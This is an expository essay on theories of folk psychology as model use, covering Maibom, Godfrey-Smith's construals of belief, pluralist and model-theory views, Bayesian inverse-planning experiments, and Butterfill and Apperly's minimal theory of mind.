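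The customer does not have to represent the waiter's mental states to predict that the soup will arrive, even though its arrival depends on them. If the waiter has not heard the order, or no longer cares whether he keeps his job, the soup will not arrive. Similarly, a driver's journey depends on what happens inside the engine, but she can predict when she will arrive without thinking about pistons. The example shows that someone *could* predict a waiter's behavior from his role alone. Experiments are needed to find out how often people actually do so.

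If people often predict behaviour without attributing beliefs and desires, this affects both sides of the dispute over eliminativism. Churchland's complaints about belief and desire would not apply to much of everyday prediction. And defenders of belief, who point out how well people predict one another, could no longer cite successful predictions about waiters as evidence.

Social-normative models also differ from Giere's examples in that they describe what people ought to do as well as what they normally do. A chemist who finds that carbon dioxide at high pressure departs from the ideal gas law concludes that she chose the wrong model, but a customer whose waiter eats her dinner concludes that he has misbehaved. She may also use her model to correct him.

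### Many ways of understanding people

Maibom's waiter became one of the starting points for pluralistic folk psychology, a research programme that Kristin Andrews proposed in 2008. Pluralists use "folk psychology" broadly, for all the ways ordinary people make sense of the social world, and think philosophers have paid far too much attention to beliefs and desires. In *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, Andrews points to what people know about individuals, such as their character and past behaviour, and about groups, such as stereotypes and social norms. Someone who sees a car approach a red light predicts from the situation that it will stop. If the driver goes straight through, the onlooker may wonder about her reasons, mood or character, or may take it as confirming a prejudice about drivers like her.

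Andrews also separates prediction from explanation, which theory theorists tend to treat as the same activity in opposite directions. People want accurate predictions, but in her view they typically look for explanations that satisfy their curiosity, and an incorrect explanation can do that. Other pluralists doubt that either is the main purpose of folk psychology. Victoria McGeer observes that people who declare a belief put themselves under pressure to act on it, because others will criticize them if they don't. If the woman announces that the café makes the best coffee in town and then always goes elsewhere, her friends will want to know why. On McGeer's account, talk about beliefs partly regulates people, as the customer's knowledge of waiters does. Tadeusz Zawidzki goes further and argues that the primary function of such practices is mindshaping, which means making people more alike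 and easier to predict.

*Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"* (2013) places Maibom's 2007 paper among several attempts to escape a false choice between two views, that people attribute mental states to one another or that they merely generalize about behaviour. Her position is narrower than pluralism. Pluralists need not hold that people use models at all, and Andrews and colleagues stress that no single kind of process unites them. Maibom allows for several ways of understanding a waiter but thinks each involves a model.

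### Choosing a model for a purpose

Shannon Spaulding defends a version of the approach, which she calls Model Theory and credits to Maibom. In *How We Understand Others* (2018) she used it to bring many of the pluralists' findings back under one account. Her summary *Model Theory* starts from a core model that separates beliefs from desires and makes action depend on perceptions, memories, goals and temptations. She thinks that elements of this core are innate, which would explain why people in different cultures seem to share them. This apparent similarity is weak evidence for innateness, since people everywhere have to deal with one another and could have learned similar ways to do so.

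People build on the core to make models of particular groups and sometimes of particular individuals, adding what they know of someone's history and personality, the roles she fills and the stereotypes about people like her. Some of these models are detailed and long-standing, and others are rough sketches made on the spot. Which model people use depends on their goal.

People who need to be right, because the matter is important or the behaviour is strange, tend to use a detailed model and check it against what the other person does. A friend who fears that the woman goes to the café to avoid her husband would do this. A barista with a long queue wants speed. He will assume that the woman wants what he would want if she seems similar to him, and use a stereotype if she seems to be an outsider. Spaulding's other case is self-justification, in which people favour whatever fits their existing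 opinions and mainly explain behaviour afterwards rather than predict it. A competitor who has lost the woman as a customer may explain her visits by her poor taste in coffee.

The barista who assumes that the woman is like himself comes close to simulating her, and Spaulding accepts that models can include some simulation. Luke, a reader of her summary, asked whether simulation theory could also explain the rest of what models do. He suggested that a model of a group that likes pasta might be an instruction to imagine liking pasta when simulating its members. Spaulding answered that simulation theory is appealing because it requires so little information, since people reuse their own ways of thinking. Simulation theorists who add stored instructions about every group and acquaintance give up much of that advantage. This doesn't show that people never simulate with the help of such instructions.

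Stereotypes are a more awkward case for the view that models are not claims, because someone who thinks that librarians are shy appears to be making a claim about them, and it may well be false. Giere's distinction between models and hypotheses can accommodate this. The profile of a shy person is a model, and it would be the same if every librarian were loud. The hypothesis is that librarians fit the profile. What Spaulding calls a model of a group therefore seems to contain both a profile and a hypothesis about who fits it, and a critic can reject the hypothesis as false.

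Spaulding also allows that people may use a model without being able to describe it, whereas Maibom introduced models to explain how people can say what they know. On both accounts, people know a general pattern and have the skill to fill it in for the case at hand and apply it as closely or loosely as their purpose requires. The pattern can be a waiter's role, a stereotyped librarian or the woman who wants coffee.

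Maibom's description is so broad that it may fit cases in which people use no model. Marc Slors, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns of what he calls the model-model fallacy. A theorist commits it by using models of mindreading to describe social processes in which nobody attributes mental states, and then mistaking features of those models for what goes on in people's heads. Maibom avoids the simplest form of this mistake, because she denies that the customer usually thinks about the waiter's mind. But the social-normative model may raise a similar problem, since the customer may use no model and just be used to waiters bringing food. To show that the customer uses a model, Maibom would need evidence that the customer can do something habit alone would not allow, such as working out how a waiter would behave in a restaurant with unfamiliar rules.

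### One system or several

Evan Westra agrees with the pluralists that theory theorists neglected character and stereotypes, but he includes both in a single theory of mind. As Andrews, Westra and colleagues describe his view, a character trait is a disposition to have certain mental states. A generous person tends to want to help others, to believe that doing favours is good and to feel satisfied when she gives a present. People infer the trait from what she does, then use it to predict what she will think and want next time. Stereotypes are traits that people ascribe to whole groups. Someone who hears that a stranger is a librarian expects her to be shy, and so to have a shy person's wishes and worries.

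One could extend Westra's account to Maibom's waiter. The customer would take his role as evidence that he wants to serve her and believes that she has ordered soup, and would predict his behaviour from those states, perhaps too quickly to notice. The two accounts differ in how they explain her predictions when she learns something about his mind. Suppose she sees him write down the wrong table number. She will immediately expect her soup to go to the next table. This is easy to explain if her knowledge of roles and her knowledge of beliefs belong to one system. Maibom would have to say that the customer switches to a different model, or combines two, and explain how. On the other hand, if some people could predict waiters' behaviour perfectly well but had great trouble reasoning about beliefs, it would be hard to maintain that predictions from roles always depend on attributing beliefs.

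Westra regards his account as a version of the theory theory, but whether people have one system or several is a separate question from whether they use laws or models. A single system could consist of models at different levels, with general ones for character and more specific ones for what a person wants at the moment. Spaulding considers Westra's account promising to combine with her own. He develops it in terms of predictive coding, the idea that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects itself when it is wrong. She thinks this might explain how people learn to build their models and when to use them.

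The number of systems still affects how much an eliminativist would reject. If traits are dispositions to have beliefs and desires, and there are no beliefs or desires, then nobody is generous or shy, and every prediction based on character relies on something unreal. On Maibom's account, the customer could stop attributing beliefs to anyone and still know that the waiter will bring the soup.

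## Godfrey-Smith's account: a core model open to several readings

Godfrey-Smith is mostly interested in cases where an explanation has to mention a person's beliefs, as when a friend explains the woman's walk to the café. Maibom's customer, by contrast, can predict that her soup will arrive without thinking about the waiter's beliefs. Godfrey-Smith suggests that people who attribute beliefs and desires do something like what a biologist does with the one-locus model. They build an imaginary mind from standard parts and compare it with a real person. He offers this as an account of one aspect of folk psychology and leaves open how closely this practice resembles science.

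The model's parts include beliefs and preferences, whose contents stand in logical relations, as well as emotions, sensations and moods. Anyone who knows roughly how such states affect one another can assemble a psychological profile of a particular person in seconds. Suppose two colleagues wonder whether a coworker will come to a meeting at four. One says that she is angry with the manager. The other adds that she thinks the meeting is about the new rota and wants to keep her Fridays free. They expect her to come, because someone in that state would come and argue. If she has already come and stormed out, they work backwards to possible profiles that would have led to this. Perhaps she heard that she was losing her Fridays, or perhaps she had been furious since the morning and needed only an excuse.

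The colleagues can keep using the profile without asking what, if anything, it corresponds to in the woman. Her brain may contain one state that is her belief about the rota and another that is her wish for free Fridays, or the profile may only sum up how she tends to behave. Godfrey-Smith holds that choosing between such possibilities is a separate step that people usually don't need to take.

Godfrey-Smith calls the way a user takes a model to represent its target a "construal". One person may treat a profile only as a device for turning facts about the woman's situation into predictions. Another may treat the same profile as a faithful map of her inner workings, and a third may think it gets the general layout right and the details wrong. A version is a variant of the model with a different internal structure, so the colleagues would have to change what is in the imaginary mind to produce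 a new one. They could change the construal while leaving the imaginary mind as it is, by making a different claim about the real one.

### Versions of the model

Godfrey-Smith's main example of a version of the core model is the one people use when they ask "How sure was she?" In the core model, a person either believes something or does not, but in this version belief comes in degrees.

The difference can affect a prediction. Suppose coffee is worth 10 to the woman, on some scale of how much she cares, and the walk costs her 4. If p is how sure she is that the café is open, from 0 to 1, she goes when

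10p − 4 > 0

that is, when she is more than 40 per cent sure. At 80 per cent she sets out. Now a neighbour tells her that the lights were off this morning. She thinks the lights are off on one in ten of the days when the café opens, and on nine in ten of the days when it stays shut. Bayesians, who develop this version in its most exact form, require her to revise her degree of belief by a rule of probability:

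0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

At 31 per cent she stays at home. If rain raised the cost of the walk to 7, she would need to be more than 70 per cent sure. The yes-or-no version cannot easily represent a person who risks the walk in sunshine but wants to be surer before going out in rain.

Either version can go with a weak construal or a strong one. Before the neighbour's news, the friend might mean any of these four things about her:

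| | Weak construal | Strong construal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no belief | She behaves like someone who believes the café is open | A state inside her represents the café as open and will help to cause her walk |
| Degrees of belief | Her choices fit a degree of belief of 80 per cent | Something inside her has a strength that corresponds to 80 per cent |

Lewis also noticed that people use both notions of belief. In 1994 he included both in the folk theory that he thought everyone tacitly knows, along with the "grains of salt" with which people should take each. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is a lot to include in knowledge that is supposed to resemble knowledge of grammar. On his account, people switch between versions as a conversation requires, although they must still have some sense of when the simpler one is adequate.

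Godfrey-Smith thinks philosophers also make versions of the everyday model, often without admitting it. In his view, those who write about action are tidying the model and adding to it, though they say they are analysing the concept of intention or deliberation, as if everyone already grasped its structure and only needed help stating it.

Paul Grice, the British philosopher of language, did this openly. In an address of 1974–75 he proposed a method of "creature construction", in which a philosopher imagines a series of creatures, each with only the abilities it needs for its way of life. The simplest absorb energy without moving. Later ones have to shift their posture, then search for food, and the last are rational creatures that can cope with almost any surroundings. The philosopher compares them with real animals and people, and revises them where they don't match. Grice preferred this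 to relying only on intuitions about how people use psychological words. Michael Bratman has since used the method to build up complex agents from simpler ones, adding structure where the simpler agents would run into problems. Recent neo-Gricean work adds other methods, such as modelling a company's decisions on those of a single person, or starting from general regularities as Lewis did.

Some theories of action attribute hierarchies of attitudes to people. For example, a smoker wants a cigarette, wants not to want it, and has a further attitude towards that second wish. Godfrey-Smith asks what would follow if philosophers treated the upper levels as part of a model, much as an infinite population is part of the one-locus model. They could no longer assume that every smoker has a third level, and they would have to say which features of real smokers, if any, that level resembles.

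### Four construals of belief

Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about what folk psychology claims about the inside of the head. Godfrey-Smith arranges their answers from weak to strong:

- Daniel Dennett held in 1978 that it makes no claims about the causal processes inside people. The friend who explains the walk to the café has said nothing about how the woman's brain produced it.
- Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, take it to be a purely functional theory, which requires only that something in the woman plays the roles of belief and desire. The Taj Mahal has no beliefs because it does not satisfy the theory.
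- Fodor held that common sense takes beliefs to be inner causes, with behaviour at the end of a chain of unobservable mental events.
- Stich thought that anyone who attributes a belief presupposes a good deal about how the person's mind is organised.

Stich gives the details in *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book on folk psychology. The mind he describes forms beliefs from perception and inference, generates desires, and uses both to control action. Its beliefs are complex states whose parts can recur in other states. For example, a woman's concept of water is part of both her belief that Lake Michigan contains water and her desire for a glass of it. He also thinks people assume that sincere assertions share a typical causal history in which the belief plays the central part, which would explain why a reliable lie detector seems possible to them.

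A stronger construal can be wrong in more ways, and Stich took seriously the possibility that there are no beliefs. But strong claims are not always risky. Jackson described his own claims to Godfrey-Smith as quite strong in some respects but safe, because people's behaviour supports them so well. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) defends a minimal reading, near the weak end of the range, which she considers compatible with even the most radical developments in cognitive science.

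The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides views of this kind into "heavy-duty" and "light-duty", according to how much folk psychology is committed to on each view. Godfrey-Smith thinks they all rest on a mistaken question. Each presents one possible interpretation of the belief-desire model as something the model requires. If we ask what folk psychology itself is committed to, he writes, the answer is "Nothing", and he expects this to dissolve the debate over eliminativism.

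That answer depends partly on what "folk psychology" covers. If nearly everyone who attributed a belief took it to be an inner cause, a critic could attack this shared construal and would lose little by conceding that it was not part of the model. Godfrey-Smith declines to argue about whether the term should cover the usual construals as well as the core model. But the critic needs to know whether people have a usual construal and, if so, what it is.

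Fodor relied on intuition here, but Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, looked for evidence that people regard beliefs as inner causes of behaviour and found none. In his example, a niece freely confesses a wrongdoing to her mother. She would not have confessed without believing that her mother loves her unconditionally, so the confession depends on the belief. It does not follow that the belief is part of a mechanism that produced the confession. Curry prefers Ryle's idea that a belief is a pattern in what someone does, thinks and feels. The niece tells her mother everything and feels safe with her, and the confession is part of that pattern.

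Psychologists have shown that children learn to attribute false beliefs, but their results fit either reading. A child can understand that an action depends on a belief without thinking of the belief as part of a machine. Curry knows of no experiment on mindreading designed to decide between the two readings. His review therefore undermines Fodor's confidence but does not establish that people normally adopt a weak construal.

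### The freeway, the law court and the marine

Godfrey-Smith doubts that there is one usual construal, because people use the model in such different ways. A driver who wonders whether the man ahead wants to turn left is interested only in what his car will do. People in a law court who ask whether a defendant feared for his life when he fired the fatal shot are, Godfrey-Smith says, trying to make deep claims about inner causal processes. He suggests that people tend to adopt strong construals when they assign responsibility and weaker ones when they only want a prediction, with some explanations falling in between. They also adjust their construal to the target. People apply the same model to a neighbour, the neighbour's dog and a political faction, but few who say that a faction wants an election expect to find a desire in the faction as they might in the neighbour.

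The freeway case is convincing, but the court case is less so. Courts care about motives and fears, but a jury can consider these without any view about mechanisms. Curry draws on studies by the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain accidents by causes but intentional acts by reasons. The more intentional an act seems, the more likely people are to cite what the person believed, wanted or valued. A jury that asks about the defendant's fear may want to know what reason he had for shooting.

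Suppose, though, that he both feared and hated the victim. Each state gave him a reason to shoot, and the jury must decide which one he acted on. This seems to be a question about what went on inside him, and the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that only an inner cause can settle it. Curry thinks that argument fails. On a view like his, the jurors can ask whether the man would have fired if he had hated the victim but felt no fear. They can discuss whether the shot depended on his fear in this way without a theory of what produced it. So the court may need a richer construal than the freeway case does, but it does not obviously need Fodor's.

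Another of Godfrey-Smith's cases is about how a construal can change within one conversation. In April 2003 a US marine applied for conscientious objector status, saying he did not want to kill people. As Godfrey-Smith understood it, the marine had joined the previous autumn, when the Iraq war was already approaching. What was he thinking when he joined?

People who ask this are using the belief-desire model but have not yet chosen a version or a construal. They can still make progress by suggesting that perhaps he wanted to leave home, or expected a job far from the fighting. They may then choose a more precise version and ask how likely he thought he was to see combat. Or they may adopt a stronger construal and ask what was going through his head. They then want to know which thoughts actually occurred to him at the recruiting office, and a profile of his beliefs and desires could get these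 wrong even if it explained his behaviour perfectly.

If adults can use the model with hardly any construal, children might learn to use it before they have any. Godfrey-Smith raised this possibility, but Gopnik told him that the evidence was against it. Maibom pointed out to him that a model view is compatible with many accounts of child development.

### Differences from Maibom, and a place for simulation

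Godfrey-Smith describes Maibom's view as close to his own, with two main differences. She combines Giere's ideas with those of Suppes, whose tradition relates models to the world by exact structural matches. Godfrey-Smith relies instead on a looser similarity that varies with the user's purpose. Maibom also gives no role to construals, which Godfrey-Smith considers a central advantage of treating folk psychology as a model.

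The differences are connected, because if a good model must share its target's structure exactly, a user has little room to decide how closely it should fit. But Maibom could allow for such decisions without giving up structural matches. A driver could require the model to match only the link between what the man ahead sees and what he does, and a jury could require it to match some of the states in between as well. That would give her something much like construals.

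Both philosophers present their proposals as forms of the theory theory. In simulation theory, people use their own minds as models of other minds, so it might seem to have a better claim to the word "model", but Godfrey-Smith replies that this is a different kind of model. According to simulation theory, the friend uses his own reasoning as a physical model of the woman's, much as Watson used tin and cardboard to model DNA. In Godfrey-Smith's basic proposal, the friend describes an imaginary mind, which is distinct from his own reasoning.

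He then suggests combining the two. An interpreter may be like a modeller who knows a system's parts but has no equation for how they interact, and so runs a computer simulation to find out. The friend knows that the woman is proud and loves the café, and that its owner has just insulted her, but he knows no general rule about how pride and affection interact. So he imagines being in her place and notices what he feels inclined to do. The friend then adds the result to his profile of her, the rest of which he built from general knowledge, such as that she avoids scenes in public.

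Simulation here supplies part of the model, and the account does not require all interpretation to work in one way. But in the extreme case, where the friend chooses a few beliefs and desires and leaves everything else to his own reasoning, the combination becomes hard to distinguish from simulation theory. Godfrey-Smith accepts that prior knowledge plays a very small part in such cases. He thinks they are not the whole of folk psychology, and cites work by the psychologist Rebecca Saxe to support a substantial theoretical component.

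This flexibility helps with an old complaint against the theory theory. Sellars's Jones introduced thoughts as a theoretical hypothesis, but it seems absurd that people would need a Jones to introduce anger or fear, which they know from having felt them. On Godfrey-Smith's view, parts can enter the model in different ways. A child might feel fear, learn a name for it, and start using it to interpret other people. Once fear is in the model, it gains connections that no one could learn just from feeling afraid, such as a connection to what a frightened man will admit in court.

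### Do attributions have truth conditions?

Godfrey-Smith concludes that many everyday attributions of mental states have no definite truth conditions, because people often apply the belief-desire model without settling on a construal or a version of it. The claim that the marine thought he would not have to fight may be useful even though nothing has fixed exactly what would make it true.

Godfrey-Smith illustrates this with a conference discussion at the Australian National University in July 2003. After a paper by Tim Scanlon, the audience was discussing increasingly subtle requirements for having beliefs, such as taking responsibility for recognising the role of reasons. Then Frank Jackson began a question by saying that he belonged to the faction that finds it obvious that some animals have beliefs. Godfrey-Smith recalls "a kind of uncertain shifting of gears". He thinks some people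 may have decided on the spot that animals have no beliefs, but more realised that it is often perfectly reasonable to say what a dog believes, and that they had been thinking of a different kind of interpretation. This is his impression of what others were thinking, though many readers will recognise the experience.

One could explain the shift by saying that "belief" has two senses. Godfrey-Smith objects that people might then need another sense for a three-year-old, and asks how long the list would be. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, defend just two senses. To believe something thinly is just to represent it as true. A thick belief requires something more, such as being glad that it is true, saying so openly or acting on it. They imagine a politician who can recite every reason for helping the poor but does nothing when a crucial vote on aid comes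 up. He has only a thin belief that the aid matters.

Buckwalter and colleagues use the distinction to explain some odd survey results. Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel described a student, Kate, who has learned the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, panics in an exam and writes down the right year as a guess. In one group, 87 per cent said that Kate knew the date, but only 37 per cent of another group said that she believed it. Dylan Murray and colleagues described a border collie that answers sums by barking, and 28 per cent of their participants said that the dog knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but does not believe it. When David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer made clear that they were asking about information still in Kate's mind, even if she could not recall it, about 60 per cent credited her with both knowledge and belief.

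These surveys show that people apply "believes" by different standards, and that the wording of a question can change which standard they use. Two senses of the word would explain this, but so would a single model that people compare with Kate in different respects, sometimes asking what information she has stored and sometimes whether she would stand by it. Buckwalter and colleagues also allow that there may be many ways to thicken a belief, which again raises Godfrey-Smith's question of how long the list is.

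Daniel Stoljar, who commented on an early version of Godfrey-Smith's paper, raised another possibility, that people may use a sentence in many ways while its meaning stays the same. Someone who says "It's three o'clock" at two minutes to three has said something slightly false, but the error matters only when precise timing does, as in a rocket launch. Similarly, sentences about belief could have fixed truth conditions that speakers observe more or less strictly.

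A philosopher who holds this view must say where the fixed standard lies. If it is high, she has to explain why people so often find it useful to say that a dog believes something, and why hardly anyone objects. If it is low, she has to explain why people in seminars and courts sometimes demand much more. Godfrey-Smith agrees that such explanations are possible and does not think either side bears the burden of proof. He claims only that there is some reason to consider his proposal, because it takes the variety in how people talk at face value.

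Stich's 1983 account suggests a further possibility, that "believes" has a fixed meaning which itself gives context a role. He denies that the word is ambiguous. For him, to say that Alice believes that *p* is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would typically lead the speaker to assert *p*, and the context determines which similarities count. Suppose that Alice is a child who has picked up a few sentences of physics. The producers of a quiz show don't want her to win the grand prize, so they decide against asking her what E equals in Einstein's equation, because she knows that E = mc². If they needed someone to solve a problem with the equation, they would deny that she believed it. Stich compares this to asking whether the Soviet Union was more like Canada or Cuba. The answer is Canada if the topic is climate, and Cuba if it is politics.

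An attribution of this kind works much like one of Giere's hypotheses, which are claims that a target resembles a model in certain respects. It has definite truth conditions whenever it is clear from the conversation which respects matter. Stich and Godfrey-Smith can agree about the quiz show, where the producers' purpose determines which respects matter. The marine's case is harder because people who wonder what he was thinking may not yet know what sort of answer they want.

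Even so, they can say things about the marine that are plainly false. Suppose he had sincerely told the recruiter that he hoped to be in combat by the spring. Then "He thought he would never have to fight" would be false in both the yes-or-no version and the version with degrees, and on every construal from Dennett's to Stich's. Godfrey-Smith needs to allow for this, since otherwise two people who disagreed about the marine could never discover that one of them was wrong. He could say that an attribution is true if it is true on every construal, false if it is false on every construal, and indefinite otherwise. But the strongest construals may be wrong about how anyone's mind is organised, in which case no one could ever truly say that the marine believed anything. To avoid this, Godfrey-Smith would have to ignore construals that nobody in the conversation has in mind. The speakers would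 then be relying on at least a weak construal from the start, such as that the marine would act and talk as the profile leads them to expect.

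## Evidence that people understand each other through models

Maibom and Godfrey-Smith support their view with everyday cases, such as the waiter and the marine, and with comparisons to science. Psychologists have studied similar ideas experimentally. Some have built quantitative versions of the belief-desire model and compared their results with people's judgements about what someone wants and believes.

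The most exact hypothesis is inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) to explain how people infer the mental states behind an action. A planner works out what to do from her beliefs and desires, and an observer works backwards from what she did. He assumes that she is roughly rational, considers beliefs and desires she might have, and favours those that would have made her action likely.

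### Working back from the walk

Suppose the friend sees the woman set off towards the café, but knows neither whether she wants coffee nor whether she thinks the café is open. He needs two rules. One gives the chance that a person with a certain belief and desire will choose a certain action:

P(action | belief, desire) ∝ exp(β × expected utility)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. The expected utility of an action is what it is worth to her on average, given her beliefs. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she hardly ever chooses the worse one.

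The other is Bayes' rule, which lets the friend turn these chances around:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The last term is how likely he thought that combination was before he saw her go.

Let coffee be worth 1 to her if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't. She puts the probability that the café is open at either 0.9 or 0.1. The walk costs her 0.2, staying at home is worth 0, β is 5, and the friend starts by giving all four combinations the same chance. If she wants coffee and is fairly sure of the café, going is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7 to her. Since exp(5 × 0.7) is about 33 and exp(0) is 1, she goes with a probability of 33/34, or 97 per cent. The other rows follow in the same way:

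| Wants coffee | Probability of "open" | Utility of going | Chance that she goes | Friend's estimate once she has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 97% | 51.5% |
| Yes | 0.1 | −0.1 | 38% | 20.0% |
| No | 0.9 | −0.2 | 27% | 14.3% |
| No | 0.1 | −0.2 | 27% | 14.3% |

The friend gets the last column by dividing each chance of going by the sum of all four. Adding the rows, he now thinks it about 71 per cent likely that she wants coffee and about 66 per cent likely that she believes the café is open. Both figures were 50 per cent before she left the house.

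His two conclusions depend on each other. If he learns that she cannot stand coffee, his estimate that she believed the café was open falls back to 50 per cent, because a woman who doesn't want coffee is equally likely to go whatever she believes about the café. If he learns that she does want coffee, it rises to 72 per cent. If the effort of the walk were set at 0.5 instead of 0.2, seeing her go would raise the two estimates to 87 and 83 per cent, since people seldom walk far for something they don't want or don't expect to find.

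Almost every assumption here is an idealization. The woman has only one possible reason to go, although she might be meeting someone. Her belief takes one of two values. She weighs benefits against drawbacks exactly. Her errors are random and become rarer the more she would lose by them, whereas real people also repeat the same mistakes. The friend applies Bayes' rule without error. His estimates also depend heavily on β, rising from 56 and 55 per cent at β = 1, where her walk is weak evidence, to 97 and 88 per cent at β = 20.

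The arithmetic is the same whether the friend believes that people are roughly rational or only assumes it for convenience. If he believes it, he holds a theory, which may be false. He idealizes in the scientist's sense only if he knows that the assumption is not quite true and uses it anyway. Experiments that fit the formulas to people's judgements therefore do not settle whether people hold a theory or idealize.

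### The food trucks

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested a fuller version, in which the agent moves step by step, sees only what is in his line of sight and revises his beliefs as he goes. Their participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is missing every day. From his office the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. In one animation he walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean one.

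People who watch the animation conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears. An observer who assumed the student wanted whatever he ended up walking to would have said that he wanted Korean food.

Sixteen adults watched 73 scenarios with different layouts and paths. After each, they rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot when he set out. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only a path and had to say where three food carts stood. They knew that the agent liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. On one path, he looks at the north spot, goes on to the west spot and comes back to eat at the north one. Participants concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the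 Afghani cart, evidently closed, was in the west. They were asked only about the carts, but had to work out what he had seen in order to answer.

Baker and colleagues compared their full model with three rivals. In one, the observer assumes that the agent knows where everything is. An observer of this kind who saw the woman walk to a closed café would learn nothing about whether she wanted coffee, because the walk would be equally pointless either way. In another, walking costs nothing. The third does without mental states and predicts people's ratings from cues in the agent's motion, such as whether he moves towards a truck. The figures below are correlations between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none:

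| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out one part of the model also made its predictions about the others less accurate. Baker and colleagues take this to show that people reason about beliefs, desires and perceptions together, as the friend does when he revises his estimate of the woman's belief after learning about her taste in coffee.

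But the motion cues predicted judgements about belief as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues reply that the cue-based predictions fell into two groups and missed most of the variation within each. They also had to fit ten weights for the cues to people's answers in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, whereas they could apply the full model to the new task by adjusting little more than β. This difference is better evidence for the full model than the correlations are, since almost any formula with enough adjustable numbers can match one set of ratings.

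The result for desires is less impressive than 0.91 suggests. The scenarios fell into seven types, such as those where the student checks the far spot and returns. People's ratings of his desires differed between types but hardly within them, and once Baker and colleagues allowed for type, the model's predictions for single scenarios did not help to predict the ratings. They also excluded five of their original 78 scenarios, in which no rational agent would have acted as the student did. That is reasonable for a first test, but it removed the cases that would most severely test the assumption of rationality.

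Baker and colleagues' hypothesis concerns what people infer from what, not whether they calculate as the program does. They allow that people might use shortcuts, such as guessing the student's desires first and his beliefs afterwards. They also acknowledge that experiments in economics have found many departures from rational choice. They suggest that people may plan well when they walk towards food, and that observers may then expect equally rational choices in situations where people don't make them. That would explain why people find demonstrations of irrationality so surprising. It would also mean that observers in those situations are mistaken about people, rather than knowingly using a simplified model of them.

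### Outside the toy world

Later researchers have extended the approach to cases where the observer sees no behaviour. A chewed pencil suggests that its owner was anxious, and an open door suggests that someone left in a hurry. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger) presents a computational model of how people draw such conclusions.

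Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) grant in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* that Bayesian models match the judgements of children and adults impressively well, but point out that the models have succeeded only in toy worlds with very few possible beliefs and desires. With even ten beliefs and ten desires, each of which a person either has or lacks, the friend's table would have more than a million rows.

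It is also not obvious which possibilities to list. In a classic test of whether children understand false belief, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Most people over the age of four or five say he will look in the blue cupboard. But Maxi might know that his mother prefers the green one, or think that chocolate stays in the blue cupboard every day except Thursday. Nothing in the story rules out either possibility. People ignore them because they share assumptions about what Maxi is likely to think. Apperly and colleagues believe people acquire these assumptions by talking and dealing with one another.

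In a 2024 study by Yeung, adults aged 18 to 25 interpreted a picture of a man with his daughter. With no further information, 60 per cent thought he was concentrating on what she was saying, and 20 per cent thought he was worried about some news he had for her. When Yeung told another group that the man had invited his daughter out to say he was divorcing her mother, 80 per cent thought he was worried. Adults in their fifties who were given no such hint were more likely to see him as angry. The groups were small, with twenty people in each of the younger ones. Presumably all the participants knew what anger and worry are, but they differed in which states came to mind or seemed fitting.

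Apperly and colleagues conclude that a good interpreter attributes mental states that other people, including the person being interpreted, would accept as plausible and appropriate. They think no one can accurately identify another person's mental states in practice, because a finite observer can never rule out all the alternatives. But a doctor's diagnosis may be correct even though she cannot rule out every alternative. Their evidence is more convincing about how people fill in a model. As Maibom also argued, an interpreter can know how beliefs and desires combine without knowing which ones to consider.

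### A simpler model of belief

Butterfill (2015), in *How Do Mindreaders Model Minds?*, thinks people are likely to have several models of the mental, because a cruder model can be easier to apply and still good enough for the task. A physicist putting up a garden fence, for example, uses a crude model of solid objects rather than quantum mechanics. If so, observers could tell which model of the mental a person is using from the cases where it goes wrong, since these differ between models.

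Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly worked out a crude model in detail to explain an apparent conflict between experiments with adults. In one experiment, people took longer to say where a ball was if an onlooker had a false belief about it, even though the onlooker was irrelevant to the task. This suggests that adults keep track of others' beliefs automatically. In another, people were slower to answer an unexpected question about someone's belief than a matching question about the facts, which suggests that they don't track beliefs automatically. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) propose that adults have two ways of keeping track of beliefs, and that only one of them involves thinking about beliefs as such.

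They compare this with avoiding poisonous food. Someone who has never heard of toxins can still avoid most bad meat by its smell. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether belief has anything like a smell, some simpler feature that goes along with it in most everyday cases. Their answer is a relation they call registration, which holds between a person, an object and a place. A person registers an object at a place if that is where she most recently encountered it, and she encounters an object, roughly, when it is near enough, well enough lit and not behind a screen. They build their minimal theory of mind from four principles:

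1. Bodily movements form units directed at goals.
2. Nobody can direct an action at an object she has not encountered.
3. Her action succeeds only if she registers the object where it really is.
4. When she acts on an object, she acts as if it were where she registers it.

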